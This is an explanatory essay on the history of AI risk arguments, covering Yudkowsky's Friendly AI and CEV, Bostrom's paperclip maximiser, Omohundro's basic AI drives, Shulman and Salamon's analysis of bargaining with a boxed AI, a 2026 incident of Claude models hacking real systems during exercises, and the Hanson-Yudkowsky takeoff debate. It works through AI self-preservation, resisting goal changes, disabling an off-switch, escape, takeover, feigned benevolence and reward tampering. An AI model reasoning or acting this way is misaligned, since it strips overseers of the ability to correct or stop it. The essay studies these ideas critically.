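Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of an AI company called Webmind, praised *Creating Friendly AI* as "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years, but he disagreed with a good deal of it. In essays over the next few years, he doubted that an AI would keep a goal as specific as being good to human beings through repeated self-modification. He thought broad values such as joy, growth and choice were more likely to last. Yudkowsky reasonably replied that an AI that wants to be Friendly will reject any change that it expects to make it less so. This requires the AI to predict the effects of its own changes very well. But Goertzel's alternative also has a serious drawback, because an AI that values joy and growth in general might prefer to replace people with something happier.

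Goertzel also expected researchers to learn how to make AI safe mainly by experimenting with simple AI systems. Yudkowsky had relied on a similar assumption when he predicted that small mistakes would show up in the laboratory first. Neither could rule out a fault that would appear only once an AI became powerful.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in 2003 that Yudkowsky had left out politics. Yudkowsky expected regulation to do more harm than good and trusted the most advanced projects to have the best researchers. Hibbard thought history gave little reason to trust the good intentions of a few individuals, and he wanted governments to enforce safety. He also complained that only a superintelligence could work out what Friendliness was as Yudkowsky defined it, which left unclear what would guide the AI before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky's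 answer was that the programmers would. The two objections therefore support each other, because the more the AI depends on its programmers, the more it matters who they are and who supervises them.

In 2001 Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then build more intelligent machines whose basic motive was to produce happiness. Yudkowsky objected that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would not mistake a tiny picture for a happy person. He was surely right, but if training has taught an AI to value whatever looks like a smile, it can know the difference and still prefer the pictures.

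Luke Muehlhauser, who took over the institute in 2011, later called *Creating Friendly AI* both brilliant and frustrating. He credited Yudkowsky with addressing problems that most machine ethics researchers had left alone, such as wireheading, the usual name for Eurisko's kind of cheating. But he complained that Yudkowsky invented his own vocabulary, never mentioned utility functions, and cited hardly any of the relevant work, including Good's. As a result, a specialist in decision theory would have had to translate the argument into familiar terms before checking it, and few had reason to make the effort.

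### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Even if programmers can describe an AI's goal only imperfectly, someone has to say what that goal is. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped that the right structure would lead any team's AI to much the same goal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should start from what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions.

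Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B, so handing him box A would not help him. Fred would have chosen box B if he had known the facts, and Yudkowsky called this informed choice Fred's *volition*. An AI would have to work out, or extrapolate, the volition of everyone alive. Yudkowsky defined the result as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

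The diamond is an easy case, since Fred would accept the correction as soon as he looked in the box. Yudkowsky used three terms to describe harder cases. *Spread* is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would be unhappy with a banana and equally unhappy without one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person who has it now. The greater these are, the less the AI should rely on the result, especially as a reason to act rather than hold back. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

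Burden and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky did not fully specify how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. He offered two sensible rules, but neither sets a numerical threshold. He rejected simple majority voting, because a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted more agreement for steering people towards one particular future than for ruling one out.

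The threshold would be hard to set. If the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their feeling, the 10 per cent would need to care more than six times as much as the 60 per cent to prevail. Even that rule requires someone to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which economists have argued about for generations. The choice could decide a dispute about religion or the treatment of animals. Yudkowsky wanted to keep programmers from imposing their own values on everyone, but whoever sets the threshold still has a good deal of influence.

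Yudkowsky might have replied that the threshold is only a starting point. In a post to SL4, he explained that extrapolated humanity could change the process, or decide to write something other than a Friendly AI. This helps only if the first version is good enough to recognise that people would want it changed. Human values may also not converge, which LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the main problems with the proposal. It also records that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. He thought he had confused a way of starting an AI with a description of a good world to live in.

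### From building to warning

By 2004 Yudkowsky thought that choosing a goal for an AI was easier than designing one that would keep any goal its makers intended without wiping out humanity. He called destroying humanity the "easier problem" and listed ways to do it, such as tinkering until something began to improve itself. He added that faster computers make this easier and help "not at all" with Friendly AI. In 2000, by contrast, he had wanted to secure the hardware as soon as possible.

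In blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky recalled having assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, which explains why he had been content in 2000 to let the AI decide what to do next. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his "naturalistic awakening" to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In *Creating Friendly AI*, written in the middle of that period, he already thought that failure could deprive humanity of its future, but he was still confident that a well-structured AI would correct most of its makers' mistakes. He later dismissed everything he had written up to 2002 as obsolete.

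The institute's official aim changed more slowly. Until 2006, its tax filings kept the original wording, which committed it to creating a self-improving AI. Burden and colleagues find it unclear exactly when the institute stopped trying to bring about advanced AI and turned to making it safe. For some years it did both. In 2004 Yudkowsky was warning that a careless project could kill everyone, but he still hoped that his own project would finish first.

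## Why a machine's goals might be dangerous: papers of 2003 to 2008

Much of the case for worrying about a machine's goals was already in *Creating Friendly AI*, but few academics were likely to work through it. Between 2003 and 2008, three shorter papers made the case in a form that other people could repeat and criticize. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could have any goal, even a trivial one. Yudkowsky explained how well-meaning programmers might give it a bad one. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a powerful machine reasons to resist people and take their resources.

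### Paperclips

The best-known example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom thought people misjudge superintelligence largely because they picture it as a person. Humans are rarely willing slaves, so people expect a clever machine to resent its orders. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could plausibly want only to serve. But its sole goal could equally be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing a goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

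The machine in this story doesn't hate anyone, and it reasons perfectly well. People die because the factories need the planet.

Bostrom said little in defence of the premise that a machine could be intelligent without being benevolent, beyond calling such a machine "perfectly possible". The premise is plausible, though, because intelligence here means skill at predicting the results of actions and choosing actions that achieve a given goal. The knowledge that helps a scientist cure a disease would also help a murderer spread it. Bostrom even expected a superintelligence to be better than people at ethics, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning. This is consistent with the premise, because a machine could understand a moral code without caring about it, just as a historian can understand Aztec religion without wanting to sacrifice anybody.

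Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive not to do it. This view, called moral internalism, offers less protection than it seems to, because the motive could be weak, and a machine could predict what people will call wrong without making any moral judgement of its own. When Yudkowsky put the question to the economist Bryan Caplan, Caplan (2016) found it too full of philosophical jargon to answer but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defended a narrow version of Bostrom's premise in *General Purpose Intelligence*, which starts by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. If he is right, somebody could build a paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't follow that anybody is likely to.

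Bostrom argued, as Yudkowsky had in 2001, that a machine would resist having its goal changed because it would judge the change by the goal it already has. He saw this mainly as good news, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly will want to stay friendly. He added that the argument need not apply to people, who have competing desires and may have no top goal. It does apply to a machine with one clearly identified goal, and Bostrom recommended building that kind of machine for this reason. The recommendation is risky, because the same structure would keep a paperclip machine making paperclips.

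Bostrom nonetheless wanted superintelligence "as soon as possible", though with great care, because like Yudkowsky in 2000 he expected it to protect people from nanotechnology. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of ending human history and superintelligence a 20 per cent chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 per cent. But this assumes superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years let researchers halve its risk, the total falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent, and waiting is slightly safer.

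### The temptation to imagine a person

Yudkowsky tried to explain why people find it so hard to imagine a mind that isn't human. Yudkowsky (2006) circulated *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* two years before it appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. (He wrote the book's chapter on cognitive biases as well.)

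People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because human brains are built alike, and Yudkowsky argued that evolution guarantees the likeness. If an organ needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only 1 person in 1,024 will have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the organ. Complicated machinery therefore has to be nearly universal within a species. No such process makes AIs resemble people or one another, and Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might be "less similar to one another than you are to ...".

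He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once, but when retelling stories about God, they described someone in one place doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a supercomputer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake, though not as strongly. The experiment shows that people can picture an unfamiliar mind in a way that contradicts what they believe about it. It is weaker evidence that they will misjudge an AI's motives, since the stories were about location and attention.

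Yudkowsky urged his readers not to invent reasons why any sufficiently intelligent machine would turn out to be kind. As an example of such reasoning, he used old science fiction magazine covers that showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. If someone objected that an insect would prefer other insects, the illustrator might reply that a clever insect would notice how much nicer human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

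He was just as critical of people who assume a superintelligence would be hostile. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, he wrote, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because nobody has shown that it would want to bake them. He called this error the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, and his examples of it include the argument that people shouldn't build AI because it could wipe them out. He thought it was a mistake to make predictions about "AIs" in general, and that the task was to find one particular design that people had good reason to trust.

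### Choosing the wrong goal and building the wrong goal

Yudkowsky divided failures at this task into two overlapping categories. In a *philosophical failure*, the programmers build what they intended, but it turns out not to benefit anyone. He imagined idealists who program an AI to bring about communism or libertarianism because they expect it to make people happy. If they are mistaken, the AI still imposes the political system, because they made that its goal rather than happiness. Bostrom had worried about a similar failure, in which a machine creates a world that people now think they want but that lacks something essential to a good life.

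In a *technical failure*, the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that he admitted might be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then correctly classified another 100 photographs, 50 of each. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

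He thought Hibbard's plan for machines that produce human happiness could fail in the same way. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiling faces only by pleasing people, so the plan seems to work. Once the AI is powerful enough, it can produce tiny pictures of smiles instead, and the programmers can no longer correct it.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one kind of neural network. The correction is fair, but the problem remains, because any method that learns from examples can pick up a feature they all happen to share, even if it isn't the one the programmers intended.

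Engineers usually discover such faults and fix them. Yudkowsky doubted that they would get the chance with AI, and he compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, a single one sets off about 1,700 in all before the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process can go on indefinitely. The comparison supplies the premise that Good had left out, but it doesn't show whether the average for a real AI would be above or below one. Nobody could measure that average as Fermi had measured his neutrons, because no self-improving AI existed.

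### Omohundro's chess robot

Yudkowsky had warned against predicting what AIs in general will do, but *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain "drives". By this Omohundro meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", not feelings. He avoided the cheesecake fallacy by deriving these drives from the goals a machine already has, arguing that some things are useful for almost any purpose.

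He explained the idea with a chess-playing robot in a talk that March, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). The robot chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented to make the steps easier to check. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It expects to run for another 1,000 days, playing ten games a day and winning half of them, so its expected utility is 5,000.

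The robot has a reason to improve itself. If it spends 100 days rewriting its code and then wins 60 per cent of its games, it can expect 5,400 wins (900 remaining days × 10 games a day × 0.6). It also has a reason to study its own workings first, because a botched change could spoil all its future play. Omohundro thought forbidding self-improvement would be useless, because the robot would treat the ban as another obstacle. For example, if its designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a second machine without the aversion.

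A machine also has a reason to make its goals clear and consistent. Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so could drive in circles for ever. A robot with circular preferences among chess openings could waste its computing time switching between them. If it gives every outcome a number and prefers higher numbers, its preferences can't be circular, because numbers can't be ranked in a circle. Omohundro used this argument to justify the assumption that advanced AIs will maximise expected utility.

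The chess robot will resist changes to its goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) considers what happens if somebody tries to make it play checkers as well. If the change would halve the time it spends on chess, it can expect only 2,500 wins at chess. The robot refuses because it judges the change by its current goal, which is only chess, even though the altered robot might be delighted to play checkers. Bostrom's paperclip machine resists for the same reason. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. In one, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, a system might add to its goals a wish for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show its enemies the new code to deter attacks.

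The robot will also protect the way it measures success. It has to keep count of its wins somewhere. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can stop playing and just raise the number, much as Eurisko's rule took credit for discoveries it hadn't made. But a false count is no use to a robot whose goal is to win real games, and could lead it to make bad decisions. Omohundro thought designers could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the world, but he didn't explain how to make a machine pursue real wins when its only evidence of them is its own records.

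The most famous drive is self-protection. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot's owners will switch it off for good tomorrow, which would lower its expected total by 500 wins. If it can disable the switch by giving up one day's play, or 5 wins, it will win more games on average by doing so. Omohundro said his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, but Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that people in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

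Finally, the robot has a reason to acquire resources and use them efficiently. More computers would let it play more games and find better moves, and it should use each hour of computing where it adds the most wins. Its goal gives no weight to the harm it does to the owners of the computers it takes, so Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The same reasoning explains why the paperclip machine is deadly. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that people need scarce resources to survive, and that AIs may have other uses for those resources. They added that a dangerous AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, to avoid being destroyed.

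### When the drives weaken

An ordinary chess program has never blocked anyone from switching it off. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems site, explains that such a program searches only among chess moves. Disabling a switch is not a chess move, so the program's goal gives it no reason to do so, however fast the computer. The post is right about chess programs, and its argument shows that a goal alone isn't enough to produce the drives. The system must also be able to represent itself and its switch, and to act on them. Omohundro's robot is assumed to have these abilities. An AI agent that runs commands on real computers has them too, so the objection is much weaker for such agents.

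The drives also depend on how much the system stands to gain. If the chess robot has only 200 days left, spending 100 of them on self-improvement leaves it with 600 expected wins instead of 1,000, so it should keep playing. If it wants to win only the present game, it has little use for a second data centre. Limiting the goal is not a complete safeguard, though. A robot that wants exactly 100 wins might keep gathering computers to make sure it had counted them correctly, unless its goal penalised the extra effort.

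Resistance from people can change the calculation too. Suppose the robot's attempt to disable its switch has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and its owners scrap any robot that tries. Trying now gives an expected 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 wins and doing nothing gives 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500, so the robot leaves the switch alone. It might even accept the change to its goal if its owners are sure to scrap it otherwise, because 2,500 wins at chess are better than none.

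Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, developed this objection. He argued that the drives are less threatening in AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. An AI that is less likely to win a conflict has less reason to start one, provided people offer it a worthwhile reward for cooperating.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on her joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute imagined an AI in a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80 per cent chance of getting out and taking over the universe, and a 20 per cent chance that its makers catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a small reward. With shutdown valued at zero, the AI should try to escape only if it values the universe at more than 1.25 times the reward.

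Whether an AI would prefer a small guaranteed share of the universe to a gamble on all of it depends on its goal. Salamon considered AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for the maximum, the AI will take a guaranteed trillionth over a 10 per cent chance of everything. If the maximum is too high to reach even with the whole universe, and the AI values each copy equally, the gamble is worth 100 billion times as much to it as the guaranteed share. A paperclip maximiser is like this second AI, so it is close to the worst case for a bargain. Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, thought that such cases were rare and that most goals would make an AI cautious about gambling with resources. That is encouraging, but it depends on which goals programmers actually produce, and nobody knew how to estimate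 that.

Salamon acknowledged that the AI would have to trust people to keep their promise, though they might switch it off as soon as they discovered that it had considered escaping. The bargain also fails once the AI is strong enough to be nearly sure of winning. Shulman's objection is therefore reassuring about AIs of middling power, which might accept a bargain and help make later ones safer, but much less so about the superintelligence that Bostrom had in mind.

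### Do real systems maximise utility?

Omohundro's argument from circular preferences proves less than he needed. It shows that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing, and that an agent can avoid this by behaving as if it maximised some utility function, but that function could be almost anything. A robot that valued obeying its owners above all else would be consistent, and it would let them switch it off. The dangerous drives come from a goal about the future of the world that leaves out most of what people care about, and consistency alone doesn't produce such a goal.

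An intelligent system may not become very consistent. Omohundro cited the eight-billion-dollar human self-improvement industry as evidence that intelligent beings want to improve themselves. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that many people don't want to, and that they should count as evidence against his claim. He could reply that people are not very rational by his standard. But people would then be an example of general intelligence without utility maximisation, and AIs might be another.

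The leading systems of the 2020s are far from the design that Bostrom recommended. Their developers train enormous neural networks on text and then reward some kinds of behaviour, and no one can look inside the result and find a utility function written down. This undermines the simple picture of a machine faithfully carrying out a badly worded goal. Yudkowsky's chapter fits these systems better, since he feared that researchers would get AI to work without understanding how it worked. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI whose training leads it to do strange things that nobody asked for, though it neither hates people nor misunderstands its instructions.

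Later versions of Omohundro's argument are more careful. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as the claim that advanced AIs are likely to seek power dangerously "under certain assumptions". *The shutdown problem* concedes that nobody can be sure what goals future agents will have, and claims only that many goals would give them a reason to prevent shutdown. These claims are easier to defend than a prediction about AIs "of any design", and if they are true, the choice of goals still matters a great deal.

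Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the idea that AIs may do harm as a means to an ordinary task. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity exercises and found six in which its Claude models had reached the open internet and compromised the systems of three organisations, TechSpot reported. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers Anthropic's examination of these three incidents and a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The models were doing the hacking exercise they had been given, so the incidents are not evidence that they have a drive to survive or to gather resources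 for some lasting goal, or that they maximise utility. Six runs out of 141,006 also do not show how often a model would do this if it had the chance, and Anthropic warned, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research, that the original three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

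## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Shulman and Salamon hoped to bargain with an AI that was still weak enough to lose a fight. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008, about how long that stage would last and whether the AI would have rivals. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, including guest contributions from Shulman and James Miller.

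Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected intelligent machines to make growth far faster than it has ever been. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overpower the rest of the world, an event he called "foom", after the sound of an explosion. Hanson instead expected the whole economy to speed up together, with no single project far ahead of the others.

### Hanson's growth modes

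Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist. He distrusted detailed stories about how a technology will develop, because errors accumulate with each step. In *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), he recommended instead what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen will usually get a better forecast by asking how long their neighbours' kitchens took than by adding up the time each job should take.

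Hanson drew his comparisons from earlier jumps in economic growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) found that three periods of steady growth fit estimates of total human production over two million years well. Ten years later, he gave rounder figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

| Period | Doubling time, 1998 model | Doubling time, 2008 article |
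|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next period, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The two figures for industry differ because economists had observed a doubling time of about 15 years, while Hanson's model reaches one of 6.3 years only once the slow transition from farming is over.

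By the 2008 figures, the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson wrote that a similar jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, and his shorter estimate fits the 6.3-year figure better. But even doubling every three months would make the economy sixteen times as large each year.

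Hanson thought only a replacement for human labour could have such an effect, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. His favourite candidate was the brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain. Emulations wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to have this effect, because employers could copy a trained worker as cheaply as software instead of waiting twenty years for a new one to grow up.

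The economy had doubled about nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so by that comparison a new period was already overdue. Hanson was less confident in his predicted dates than in his predicted growth rates, because his preferred model put the transition to industry about forty years too late when he gave it only the data up to 1900. It predicted that the economy would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, and the actual figure was 37-fold.

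The larger weakness is that the pattern consists of only two jumps, or three if one counts the growth of animal brains before there were people. The early figures are also little better than guesses, and Hanson calls them "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*. Other people see one long acceleration in the same history. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, extending that trend would imply massive increases in growth this century, although growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind it. Such curves can be badly wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

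### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson asked his readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly improves its own tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but a few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson concluded that a few brilliant insights are rarely enough, because good tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

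Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse is nothing like a bigger prefrontal cortex, because Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not change the brains designing the tools.

Hanson also argued that the people who start a new period of growth gain less of an advantage each time. Early humans displaced their competitors, but Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe by starting the industrial revolution. He attributed this to both better sharing of information and trade, since a country that depends on its neighbours tends to enrich them as it grows. He supposed that imitators catch up after some fixed fraction of a doubling time. If so, a faster economy would not give leaders a longer lead, but imitators who now need a year to catch up would have to do so in days once the economy doubled every few weeks.

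### When the improver improves itself

Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the old growth pattern to continue. In the discussion of *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he complained that Hanson was "just extending the same graph on outward". He argued that through nearly all of history, whatever did the improving had stayed much the same while it improved something else. Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't make natural selection work better. Scientists have accumulated enormous knowledge with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. There are rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, which changed how natural selection itself works. The self-improving AI he had planned in 2000 would break completely with this pattern, because it would redesign itself.

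*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares this to reinvesting the income from a bond. Someone who puts £1,000 into bonds at 5 per cent has £6,000 after a century if they keep the interest in a drawer, and about £131,500 if they use it to buy more bonds.

Like Good's explosion, this kind of growth depends on the gains not shrinking too quickly, and Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that they don't have to. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains at a roughly constant pressure for about five million years, without needing exponentially more time for each further step. The human brain ended up three times the typical size for a primate of our build, and humans became capable of far more than chimpanzees, including travel to the Moon. Yudkowsky concluded that the gains had not collapsed by the time evolution reached human intelligence, and he saw nothing special about that level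 that would make them collapse just above it.

This is reasonable evidence against a barrier below human level, but weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion above it. Yudkowsky himself said only that it "lightly suggests" a threshold beyond which intelligence becomes far more powerful. It is also unclear how much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from better brains. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not invent a rocket, or even farming. People got so far ahead by learning from one another over thousands of generations, which fits Hanson's view fairly well.

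Yudkowsky replied that humans had not shared their advances with chimpanzees. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, an imaginary sceptic who has never seen human civilisation insists that chimpanzees will be 95 per cent as good as humans at trading ideas because they share 95 per cent of the same genes. Hanson answered that chimpanzees missed out because species can't exchange genes, whereas people constantly copy one another's inventions. He asked what would stop AI developers from doing the same. Yudkowsky thought the AIs' designs would stop them. He argued that even two copies of one program would store what they learned about apples in different forms if they learned it separately, and that two programs with different designs would find it even harder to use each other's improvements.

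Yudkowsky also described how an AI might speed up without any new ideas. Suppose it runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. If this makes it only ten times as fast, it needs five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement has far more hardware to run on. He thought that hiring more people was a poor guide to the effect of adding computing power, because four chimpanzees don't add up to one human being.

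### What the returns would have to be

Equations of the kind Yudkowsky used, which relate how fast something grows to how large it already is, are the standard way to model feedback, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains. A convenient version appears in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*:

g = s × y^B

Here y is how capable the AI is, g is its growth rate, and s is a constant that sets the starting speed. B determines whether growth speeds up or slows down as the AI gets more capable. Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

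- If B is 0, every doubling takes a year. This is ordinary compound growth.
- If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the AI's capability does. The doublings take a year, then six months, then three months, and the AI passes any level one cares to name in less than two years, unless it reaches some physical limit.
- If B is −3, each doubling takes eight times as long as the last: one year, then eight, then sixty-four. After a century the AI is only about nine times as capable as at the start, and its progress has almost levelled off.

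Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would either peter out or go "foom", because a gradual rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Under the equation, a gradual rise seems possible across a wider range of returns than he implied. A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, which take ten years if B is 0, about seven and a half if B is 0.1, and about fourteen if B is −0.1. The starting speed also matters. A commenter on the post pointed out that compound growth can happen at any speed, and an AI that doubled every day would be alarming even if its doubling time never shortened.

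In effect, Hanson thought that B usually stays near zero and that s jumps very rarely. He pointed out that an economy contains dozens of things that speed one another up, and that together they nearly always produce steady exponential growth. If you pick two of them and leave out everything that slows them down, "your math can suggest accelerating growth to infinity". He also doubted there were enough good ideas to find. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's power would make it about a million times as powerful, and he didn't think that was nearly enough to take over the world.

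Yudkowsky believed that correcting the human mind's obvious flaws would make scientific thinking at least a thousand times faster, because scientists spend so much time clinging to silly ideas or going to the bathroom. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This was a fair reply, since someone can list flaws without knowing how hard they are to fix.

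### What each man conceded

Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when considering major innovations. This was awkward because Hanson had shown that the largest jumps in growth didn't closely match the changes to thinking that Yudkowsky considered most important, such as writing and science. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he accepted that farming was "a watershed invention".

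Yudkowsky also declined to give a timetable. He thought real progress would include too many lucky breaks and bottlenecks for mathematics to predict, so he would stick to "AI go FOOM". A reader objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't rule out six months either. Yudkowsky later wrote that his core argument would still hold if the rise took two years. That was a sensible concession, but two years is long enough for competitors to notice and respond, so his case then depended much more on his argument that improvements are hard to share.

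Hanson's most important concession was about method. He wanted people to test a theory on familiar events before using it on remote ones. Yudkowsky asked how that rule would have helped anyone foresee the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson accepted that some observers "may well not have had enough" evidence to forecast it decently. The outside view can therefore fail on the kind of event they were debating, although this doesn't make Yudkowsky's alternative reliable. Hanson also conceded that the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly, and that the brain's design could be improved on substantially.

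By 7 December, Hanson had narrowed the dispute to how much an AI's power depends on its architecture (its basic design) and how much on its content (the many smaller things it has learned). One team with a brilliant idea could leap ahead if architecture matters most, whereas if content does, developers will buy, copy and accumulate it at similar speeds. Hanson had looked at AI research and seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts". Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insight.

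They made no further progress. On 10 December Hanson wrote that there was "just not much there" at the core of the case for foom. The next day Yudkowsky listed his positions without trying to justify them, because he felt that Hanson still had not understood them. They held a live debate in June 2011 on whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Hanson argued that they would not. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* records that he attributed his "win" to the fact that contrarians usually win such debates.

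### The predictions in late 2026

Neither man foresaw how developers would build powerful AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes Hanson's scenario less relevant, and that in 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for a gradual rise. In a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky recalled being asked whether he used neural networks and replying, "I think emphatically not." The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks. He has since acknowledged that this kind of AI improved faster and earlier than his position in the debate had implied.

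Hanson was closer to being right about content. He had told Yudkowsky that an AI's builders would need "to inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and today's developers do this by training on enormous amounts of human writing. He was less right about his example, Cyc, a database into which people had been typing common-sense facts for 23 years.

Hanson has also been right so far about competition. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers are some months behind with models that anyone can download. No project is far ahead of the others. All of them depend on outside investors and on chips and electricity that other companies supply, as Hanson's argument about trade would suggest. The leading laboratories may be further ahead than their public models suggest, though, because they also have stronger models that they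 have not released.

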